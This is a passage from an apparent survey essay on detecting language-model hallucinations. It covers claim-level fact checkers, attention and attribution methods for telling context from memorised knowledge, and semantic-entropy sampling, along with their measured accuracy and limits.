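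Even this test depends on what the hearer already knows. In one of the paper's examples, a passage lists the running times of three films, and the sentence being checked gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. To agree, the hearer has to add up the times and know that the three films make up the trilogy.

FActScore checks each claim in a biography against Wikipedia, using a similar standard. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. When Min and colleagues paid people about $4 per biography to check the claims, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58% and the search engine PerplexityAI scored 71.5%.

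They also automated the check by retrieving passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true or false. Their best versions came within about two percentage points of the human averages, partly because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its averages were sometimes further off.

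A model can get a perfect factual precision by writing one safe sentence. SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this with a measure called F1@K, which combines precision with recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, up to a maximum of 1. With K set at 100, the Harrison paragraph has a recall of 0.04, and the combined score is

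F1@100 = 2 · 0.8 · 0.04 / (0.8 + 0.04) ≈ 0.08

SAFE also replaces the fixed source with Google searches, so it can check claims on more topics but depends on what the search engine returns. *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

Such checks are expensive with large models. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, and testing each against five passages takes 130 to 205 entailment checks. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a small model for this step. They had GPT-4 write training documents in which every fact depended on two sentences, then write new versions without one of the two, so that the document no longer supported the fact. The model almost matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Splitting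 sentences into claims first brought no clear benefit, raising GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowering the best small model's by 1.4.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), uses checkers to rank the models that write the answers. It has 1,719 prompts with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Models must answer using only the supplied document. Judge models then check the whole response and reject it if any informative claim lacks support, so the Harrison paragraph would fail. They also reject evasive answers, because vague answers are easy to support.

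The top score was initially 83.6%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but changed the judges and their instructions. The best of the 15 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 74.2%. The newer judges are probably stricter.

### How accurate the checkers are

The standard test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 75.3% and the best MiniCheck model 74.7%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists the open model Qwen3-32B at 77.6%.

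By November 2026, the best published score was 79.45%, from the model nimble-v4-max. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that combines three models, but that score's 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two are effectively tied. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system. Its code is closed, but anyone can check the score from the predictions they released.

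The later scores include an eleventh dataset that was not in the 2024 test. On the original ten, the GauntletScore average works out at about 78.7%, only three or four points above GPT-4's in 2024. On one of the ten, ExpertQA, the leading systems all score about 60%.

Detectors with similar average scores can behave very differently. Over the 11 datasets, the GauntletScore system accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three component models, used alone, accepts 89.1% and rejects 66.6%. Much of the difference comes from the criterion, since the full system requires stronger evidence to accept a claim.

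This matters most when unsupported claims are rare. The largest dataset, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. The full system catches about 1,150 of the unsupported claims but also rejects about 2,280 supported ones, so only a third of its flags are correct. The component model catches about 1,000 and wrongly rejects about 1,100, so nearly half of its flags are correct. A careful legal editor might still prefer the full system, but someone checking hundreds of routine summaries would probably stop reading its flags.

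The judges in FACTS Grounding also agree poorly with people. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published rates imply that 68 of these were ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly rejected 42 of the other 252. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that accepted every response would have caught none of the ungrounded ones, but it would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5.

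Judges disagree with one another too. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models flagged hallucinations in 400 answers from two versions of an AI dental hygiene coach. Flag rates ranged from 3.5%, for one judge on one version, to 39%, for GPT-6.1 Sol on the other. All five judges flagged the second version more often, but usually by only a few percentage points, so most of the gap comes from differences between judges. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. Without expert labels, it is impossible to tell whether it was better at detecting hallucinations or just had a lower threshold for flagging answers.

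### Where the errors come from

Splitting text into claims is usually reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims. One misrepresented the original text, and 13 made no sense without their context. A similar check in *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor.

But small differences in splitting can change the score. *MedScore* (2025) warns about redundant claims. If the splitter also produced "*Wonderwall Music* is an album by George Harrison", the paragraph would score 5/6, or 0.83, without containing any more information. The splitter can also leave a compound sentence whole, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers sometimes accept such sentences on partial evidence. If the last sentence about Harrison stayed whole,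 the checker might accept it because the passage supports the date and his age, and the paragraph would score 1. If the checker rejected it, the paragraph would score 0.67.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that better splitting of claims into smaller ones improved verdicts when each smaller claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label, but could make no difference or do harm when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy.

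Some claims need support from several passages. If one passage gave Harrison's date of birth and another the album's release date, neither alone would entail that he was 25. The method in *MiniCheck* accepts a claim only if a single document supports it, so it would reject this claim unless a developer joined the passages first.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a French city. The last passage shares only the name of the country with the claim, so a search for the claim's words may well miss it.

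The researchers measured how much such failures matter by checking the same 293 claims against small and full document collections. The small collections contained the evidence that human annotators had chosen, and a single search found all of it for 226 of the 228 claims where this could be tested. With the full collections, which included nearly 21 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate procedures with follow-up questions did not recover the loss. These results come from one fairly small model, and the researchers had already used the claims while developing their system.

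A system can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge model concluded in its written reasoning that this refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. A further rule, triggered by the mismatch, changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran one version of the system twice, the judge model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, even though the requests were identical.

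A checker can also compare an answer with the documents correctly and still misjudge whether it is true. The legal study described earlier found genuine rulings that were missing from one of its databases, so a check against that database alone would wrongly flag them. False or outdated documents can lead a checker to accept false claims. Min and colleagues examined a Wikipedia article that says a film won its director several debut awards, while a Wikipedia table lists one. *CAAFC* (2026) examined cases in two fact-checking datasets where the stored evidence and fresh Google results differed because of their dates. In every such case, at least two of three language models chose the fresh results, though no human confirmed their choices.

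A checker built on a language model may rely on what it learned in training over what the documents say. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by deleting the sentences a checker had cited and asking it to check the claim again. One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the supporting sentence was deleted, the checker should have answered that it lacked enough information, but it still accepted the claim and cited an irrelevant sentence. Off-the-shelf models often did this. Some may have found another sentence that supported the claim, but the models' verdicts persisted through repeated deletions, which suggests that they were partly recalling the answer. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on examples with and without the evidence.

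### Looking up an answer and monitoring a state

These failures limit how useful document checkers are, but even a flawless checker would be hard to compare with the brain's reality monitoring. The internal access requirement is that the monitor reads the state it classifies, whereas a document checker reads only the finished text and some retrieved passages. It would have treated the Harrison paragraph the same way if a journalist had typed it.

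Judge models are a partial exception because they tend to favour their own output, which is partly why Cheng and colleagues use two judges. But this preference depends on the text, so a judge would also favour a paragraph that a journalist had copied word for word from its output. If the same model writes and checks the answer, the checker may also share the writer's memory and repeat its mistakes. Neither effect gives the checker access to the writer's states.

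The best reply is that people also check their perceptions against the outside world. Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, reaches for it, grasps nothing and concludes that it is "a dagger of the mind". The theory is compatible with using such evidence. One of the cues Michel discusses, from eye movements, also depends on acting and observing the result.

This reply shows that a detector can use outside evidence and still be a reality monitor. It could treat the result of a document check as one more cue, just as it might use the failed grasp.

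But Macbeth's grasp tests a particular experience. He can connect the empty hand with the dagger he sees because both are available to him. The eye-movement cue is similar, since the brain has to compare a visual signal before and after a movement it made. A document checker compares one text with another, without access to any state of the writer that it could connect with the result. Macbeth also goes on seeing the dagger after he has worked out that it isn't there ("I have thee not, and yet I see thee still"). The test corrected his belief, but the dagger still looked real. On Lau's theory, the reality monitor makes it look real, and the test with the hand is a separate, slower check on the monitor's output. Document checkers are much more like the test with the hand than like the reality monitor.

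A defender of the comparison could answer by counting the written text and the checker as part of the system. The text a language model has written so far is part of its context, so it is one of the states the model computes with as well as a report of them. If a developer combines the model and the checker in a program that drafts, checks and revises, the checker reads a state of the whole program, regardless of what its verdict then changes in the model.

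That is true, but by that reasoning a person who proofreads their own letter would also be monitoring their internal states. The text also lacks information a monitor would need, because the page number 348 looks the same whether the model copied it from the memo or recalled it. Any difference between the two cases would be in the model's activations or in how its answer would have changed with a different memo, and a document checker examines neither.

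## Measuring whether an answer came from the supplied text or from training

In 2024, three groups published methods relevant to determining whether a model copied an answer such as 348 from the memo or recalled it from training. Two examine the network's internals, and the third changes the supplied text.

### Attention on the supplied text

To compute each new token, a language model uses components called attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over those tokens and draws more information from the ones with more weight. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model attends less to its context when it makes something up. For each head, they compute

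lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

where A_context is the average weight on a token of the supplied text, and A_new is the average weight on a token of the answer so far.

If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a 400-token memo and 0.2 on the 20 tokens already written, the averages per token are 0.002 and 0.01, and the ratio is about 0.17. With 80 tokens already written, the same split would give 0.44. The ratio therefore depends on how much of the answer has been written as well as on where the head attends.

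Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model Chuang and colleagues studied, has 1,024 heads. A linear classifier takes the 1,024 ratios, averaged over a stretch of the answer, and estimates the probability that the stretch contains no hallucination. To train the classifier, they had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated parts.

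After training on question answering, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 on new questions and 0.85 on summaries. A classifier that read one layer's activations directly did about as well (0.91 and 0.84). But in these tests someone had already divided the text into hallucinated and accurate stretches. When the classifier had to judge fixed chunks of eight tokens, its AUROC on summaries fell to 0.66. Using it to choose among eight candidate continuations as the model wrote still raised the share of accurate summaries of other news articles from 49.0% to 58.6%. *LEMON* (2026) also learns from attention and is meant to monitor new models without retraining.

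GPT-4o labeled the text by whether it was accurate given the context, so the classifier would learn to accept the figure 348 if the memo contained it, even when the model had recalled it from training. The classifier therefore predicts whether the context supports an answer, although the lookback ratio it uses gives some evidence about where the answer came from.

### Separate scores for context and memory

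Each layer of a language model also contains a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's activations separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what a model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores the attention heads and the feed-forward networks separately.

The external context score takes the 10% of context tokens that a head weights most, averages their activations in the final layer, and measures how similar this average is to the final-layer activations of the newest token. The parametric knowledge score converts the activations just before and just after a feed-forward network into probabilities for the next token, and measures how much these probabilities differ. A feed-forward network that leaves the prediction at 348 scores zero, and one that changes it from 348 to 412 scores high. The method then combines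 the two:

hallucination score = α · (parametric knowledge scores) − β · (external context scores)

The first sum covers selected feed-forward networks in late layers, and the second covers attention heads that tend to copy. Sun and colleagues fit the positive weights α and β to human-labelled responses and average the result over the answer's tokens.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. On the RAGTruth dataset, the better of two versions of the method reached AUROCs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 for three Llama models, compared with 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 for the best existing method for each. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later combined this approach with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

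Sun and colleagues call their scores "intuitive proxies", and both can misidentify where an answer came from. If a head attends to the 348 in the memo but the model's answer of 348 comes from training, the context score may still be high. A feed-forward network may also change a prediction by processing what the heads retrieved, without adding anything from training. The parametric knowledge score is particularly hard to interpret because it was lower when the model had already learned the right answer than when it hallucinated. This is surprising if the score measures recall, though the model may have taken those answers from the context.

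Their analysis also shows why attention is weak evidence of causation. Hallucinations arose mainly because the model lost information that its attention heads had attended to, and less often because the heads hadn't attended to it. A model can therefore attend to the right sentence and still write something that doesn't come from it.

### Removing sentences from the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure causation more directly. Their method needs a context, a question, the model's answer and access to the model's probabilities. It randomly removes about half of the context's sentences, computes how probable the original answer now is, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model:

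log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the answer, v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if not, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which suit a linear model better than p because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure favours solutions with mostly zero weights, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

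Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. Across three tasks and two models, their method matched or beat alternatives based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention did almost as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so it may indicate causal influence in one model and not in another. The method can also expose malicious instructions hidden in a document. It ranked them as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

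The next table shows two answers that each have a probability of 0.80 when a certain sentence is present.

| | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.58 |

Answer B clearly depends on the sentence, but its content may not come from there. If the sentence names the case without giving the page, it may only have prompted the model to recall the page, much as Lewis's wizard helped cause the hallucination that matched him.

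Answer A hardly depends on the sentence. The sentence may be irrelevant, another sentence may contain the same fact, or the model may have learned the fact in training. In the last two cases, the model has another source for the answer, but it might still have used this sentence when it was present, as in Lewis's example of the censor.

Random removal can account for a backup source in the context. Suppose two sentences both give the page, and the answer has a probability of 0.80 with both, 0.75 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Removing one sentence at a time would make both look unimportant. But an ordinary linear fit to the log-odds for all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 1.79, because it includes the large fall when both are missing. Random removal can't account for a backup in the model's weights, since deleting text from the context leaves the weights unchanged.

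### When the model has already learned the answer

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this problem by controlling what models had learned. They trained models further on one set of cybersecurity documents, then asked them questions with six passages as context. Three passages came from those documents, and three were based on documents left out of the extra training.

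The extra training lowered the scores that ContextCite and two similar methods gave to passages, and it changed which passages ranked highest. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores from four methods to predict which passages were in the extra training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This test is harsher than it appears, because it included only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages. Removing one passage should make little difference, whichever set it came from. The labels also record only whether a passage was in the extra training, and a passage that the model had seen before could still have supplied its answer. But the experiment shows that a low score can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one that repeats what the model has learned.

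Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making the context and the model's memory disagree. If the context says that the capital of France is Tokyo, the answer "Tokyo" must come from the context, while "Paris" almost certainly comes from training. Tighidet and colleagues trained a probe on such conflicts in 2024. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that this method confuses an answer's origin with the way a model resolves a disagreement. A probe trained on conflicts may detect signs of the disagreement, and those signs would be no use when both sources give the same answer.

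Brink and colleagues instead give the model only one source at a time. They first test which names from a Wikipedia passage the model can supply without seeing the passage. If it can supply a name, they delete every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If it can't, they leave the name in the passage for the model to read. They then train a linear probe to distinguish the two cases from the activations at the first token of the answer. In three models, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92, where both classes count equally and 1 is a perfect score. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording helps distinguish the two cases, but much less than the activations do. The probe also beat Tighidet's on conflicts, without having trained on any.

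In the training examples, however, the name is in the passage exactly when the model has to read it there. The probe might therefore detect whether the answer is in the passage, regardless of whether the model uses it. To test this, Brink and colleagues took questions that the model could answer from memory and put the right answer into unrelated passages. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. When both a relevant passage and the model's memory contained the answer, the linear probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the context, but nobody knows which source the model used in these cases. The fall to 0.72 suggests that some of the 87.1% is due to the answer simply being present in the passage.

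*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called "Computational Reality Monitoring", a name borrowed from Johnson's work on human memory. Yu and colleagues run a model with and without a passage, measure how the activations differ, and use the difference to classify whether the passage was in the model's training data. For nine models, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95. The Wikipedia passages from the training data were older than the others, so the classifier may have partly detected their age, and the signal collapsed on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues also say that the method doesn't establish which source produced a particular answer. A model can be given a document it was trained on and still take its answer from the supplied copy.

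### Two sources in one network

These methods are the closest engineering counterpart to separating perception from imagery, because they compare two sources of the same content within one network. In the brain, signals from the eyes and imagined signals travel in different directions but activate some of the same neurons. Something similar seems to happen in language models. In a 2025 study by Zhao and others, cited by Brink and colleagues, supplied and stored knowledge passed through largely distinct sets of attention heads and then coexisted in the same activations. This is good evidence that language models at least roughly meet the common code requirement. "Paris" can come from the memo or from the weights, and the network could in principle confuse the two.

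But the supplied text is a poor substitute for the world, because a memo can contain a misprint. And not everything that comes from the weights is like imagination. A correctly recalled 348 and an invented 412 both come from the weights, and none of these methods is designed to tell them apart. The brain's reality monitoring makes a similarly broad distinction, since "internally generated" covers accurate memories as well as daydreams.

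ContextCite and Brink and colleagues' probe come closest to meeting the origin requirement. ContextCite measures what the answer depends on, and the probe was trained on examples whose source the researchers controlled. Both can be wrong when the context and the weights contain the same fact, but the requirement allows fallible cues. The classifiers based on lookback ratios and on Sun's two scores use cues to origin, but they predict whether the context supports the answer.

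A larger difficulty is that these quantities are usually computed by an engineer's tool, not by the model itself. ContextCite runs the model dozens of times on edited contexts, so no ordinary run produces its scores. A probe needs only one run, but the model may never use the information that the probe reads. The same doubt applied to the decoder that used the activity of patients' neurons to distinguish seen from imagined objects.

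An experiment by Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, suggests that models use some information of this kind. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations when a document supports its answer and when the document is irrelevant. They then added or subtracted this difference while two models answered questions with false documents, such as one that gave Tokyo as the capital of France.

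Subtracting the difference in activations made the models switch to the answer from training in 71% and 51% of cases, even though they had instructions to follow the document. When the instructions included a warning that the document might be wrong, adding the difference made them switch to the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4% of answers in three of the four tests and 24% in the other. The same difference also affects how the models respond when someone later asks where an answer came from.

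Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether these activations represent that a relevant document is available or that the model has used it. If they represent availability, they could help the model choose a source before it has an answer, whereas the reality monitor classifies a signal that already exists.

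## Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Comparing the dates is enough to tell that at least two are wrong, without looking up the correct date or examining the network. Detectors based on repeated sampling automate this comparison.

### Comparing an answer with other samples

When a model answers the same question several times, correct answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones. According to *HalluScan*, this observation inspired "self-consistency" methods, which measure how much the answers agree. How much they vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

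*SAC3* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The model first answers at a low temperature, then answers the same question several more times at a higher one. A smaller language model compares the first answer with each of the others, and the detector converts the results into a score between 0 (the answers agree) and 1 (they disagree).

Manakul, Liusie and Gales developed a well-known version in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). They used articles written by GPT-3 to test five ways of measuring agreement, from counting shared word sequences to asking a language model. The method needs no database or access to the model's probabilities, so it works on a commercial chatbot.

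Suppose a model answers that a court ruling begins on page 348. Ten further samples give 348 six times, 384 three times and 412 once. A simple score is the fraction of these samples that disagree with the first answer, which here is 0.4. If the first answer had been 412, the same samples would have given a score of 0.9.

### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different answers, without singling out a first answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it widely known in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

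Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities. With language, it's hard to decide what counts as a separate possibility. A program that compares strings would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three answers, even though the model is giving the same answer each time. Semantic entropy therefore counts each meaning as one possibility.

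The detector samples about ten answers and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, according to a language model that judges entailment. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, which gives a probability p for each meaning, and computes

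semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

When a company hides its model's probabilities, a "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group instead. The next table shows this version applied to the ten page numbers.

| Answer | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 348 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 384 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 412 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The result is 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. Ten different page numbers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, even if the page number is wrong. A developer picks a threshold and flags every question whose entropy exceeds it.

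### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues knew their method could not catch repeated errors, and they aimed it at one kind of hallucination. They use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, falsehoods that earn the model a reward in training, and errors that it repeats because its training text contained a common misconception.

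This technical sense differs from the clinical one. The psychiatrist in Schnider's case repeatedly left her therapy sessions because of the same false idea. If someone had asked her ten times where she was going, she would probably have given the same answer each time and so passed a sampling check.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, although Gal also co-wrote both papers on semantic entropy. They call a wrong answer a confabulation only if the model stays wrong, and never expresses doubt, however they rephrase the question or adjust the instructions and sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from experiments in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah.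 By this definition, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The researchers withheld any passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Each detector had to predict whether the model's low-temperature answer was wrong.

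| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten samples over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own probability that its answer is true, after it has read several of its answers and some solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

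Naive entropy also uses repeated samples, so most of the 0.10 gap between its score and semantic entropy's is probably because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a case to detect, including errors that the model repeated. The scores therefore understate how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They infer that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' errors, because the method can detect little else and still outperformed methods that can detect other kinds of error.

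Some false alarms came from the grouping step. When Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged the question.

### Reading the entropy from a single pass

Sampling methods usually generate five to ten answers to each question, which takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a better statistical estimate of semantic entropy and needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

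Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, needed extra samples only during training. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations during a single answer, then sampled ten more answers and labelled the question as having high or low semantic entropy. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations. Training doesn't require correct answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model.

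In most tests, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well when given the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. To check that the probes weren't relying on something incidental, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, even though it had been trained on questions without passages.

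The probes detected hallucinations less accurately than full sampling did. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, they did better than probes trained directly to predict whether an answer was correct, by about 8 points of AUROC (out of 100) for Llama-2-7B and 10 for Mistral-7B. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations than correctness because correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

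### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's wrong low-temperature answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total.

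In tests on four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If every error has an entropy of 0, the detector gives the same score to right answers with an entropy of 0 and ranks all other right answers as more suspicious than the errors. Ties count as half, so if 80% of the right answers had an entropy of 0, the AUROC would be 0.40. Other detectors, including classifiers that use the model's activations, also did worse on self-consistent errors, and this result is more informative.

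Models rarely share the errors they repeat. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Asking a second model would therefore expose many errors that asking the first one again would miss.

Post-training may contribute to the problem. In *The Alignment Tax*, independent researcher Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones there. A different way of grouping the answers raised the figure to 79%. The post-trained version of Qwen3-14B gave answers with a single meaning on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the version without post-training. But the rate was only 5.5% for a post-trained Llama model and 1.0% for a post-trained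 Mistral model, so the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model.

Agreement among all the sampled answers isn't strong evidence that they are true either. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have learned the right one, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all such errors.

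Fine-tuning can make some repeated errors easier to detect. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. They trained three small models on several differently worded versions of each right answer. After training, the models' answers varied in wording on all questions, but varied in meaning mainly when the models were hallucinating. For a Qwen model on trivia, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one answer per question, raised it to 0.80, so the varied wording accounts for only part of the gain.

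When models admit uncertainty, the errors that remain are harder to detect. Kim and colleagues sorted the incorrect responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B into persistent errors, errors corrected by some change to the prompt or settings, and expressions of doubt.

| Instructions | Persistent errors | Correctable errors | Expressions of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
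| Including one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

With the second set of instructions, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the remaining persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. Results varied widely between them, so these averages are rough. The detectors gave their highest scores to expressions of doubt, which a reader could have recognised without a detector.

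The 2026 experiments by Li, Liu and Kim mainly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how often the largest current models repeat their errors. Tan's results suggest that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. If developers also teach models to decline when they are unsure, sampling may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### True answers that vary

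Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. Suppose the question is "Name a member of the Beatles", and ten samples give John four times, Paul three times, George twice and Ringo once. The entropy is 1.28, higher than for the page numbers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes this as confusing diversity with uncertainty. It also points out that the method counts "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as different answers, although the first implies the second.

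Entropy can be low for an ambiguous question even when the model has only guessed what the question meant, according to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). If someone asks "Who won the final?" without naming a competition, a model may settle on one final and give its winner every time.

Long answers are also a problem because two of them rarely mean exactly the same thing. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of groups. If each of ten samples forms its own group, the discrete entropy is always 2.30 and carries no information.

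Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by checking one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the detector averaged the entropy over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

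But the claims in a long answer depend on one another. If a biography names a university that its subject never attended, the model may then describe the subject's professors there with little uncertainty, because the university is now part of its context. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint by Chakrabarti (2026), measured semantic entropy for unsupported claims by four small Qwen models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how well entropy would separate them from supported ones.

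### Signal and noise

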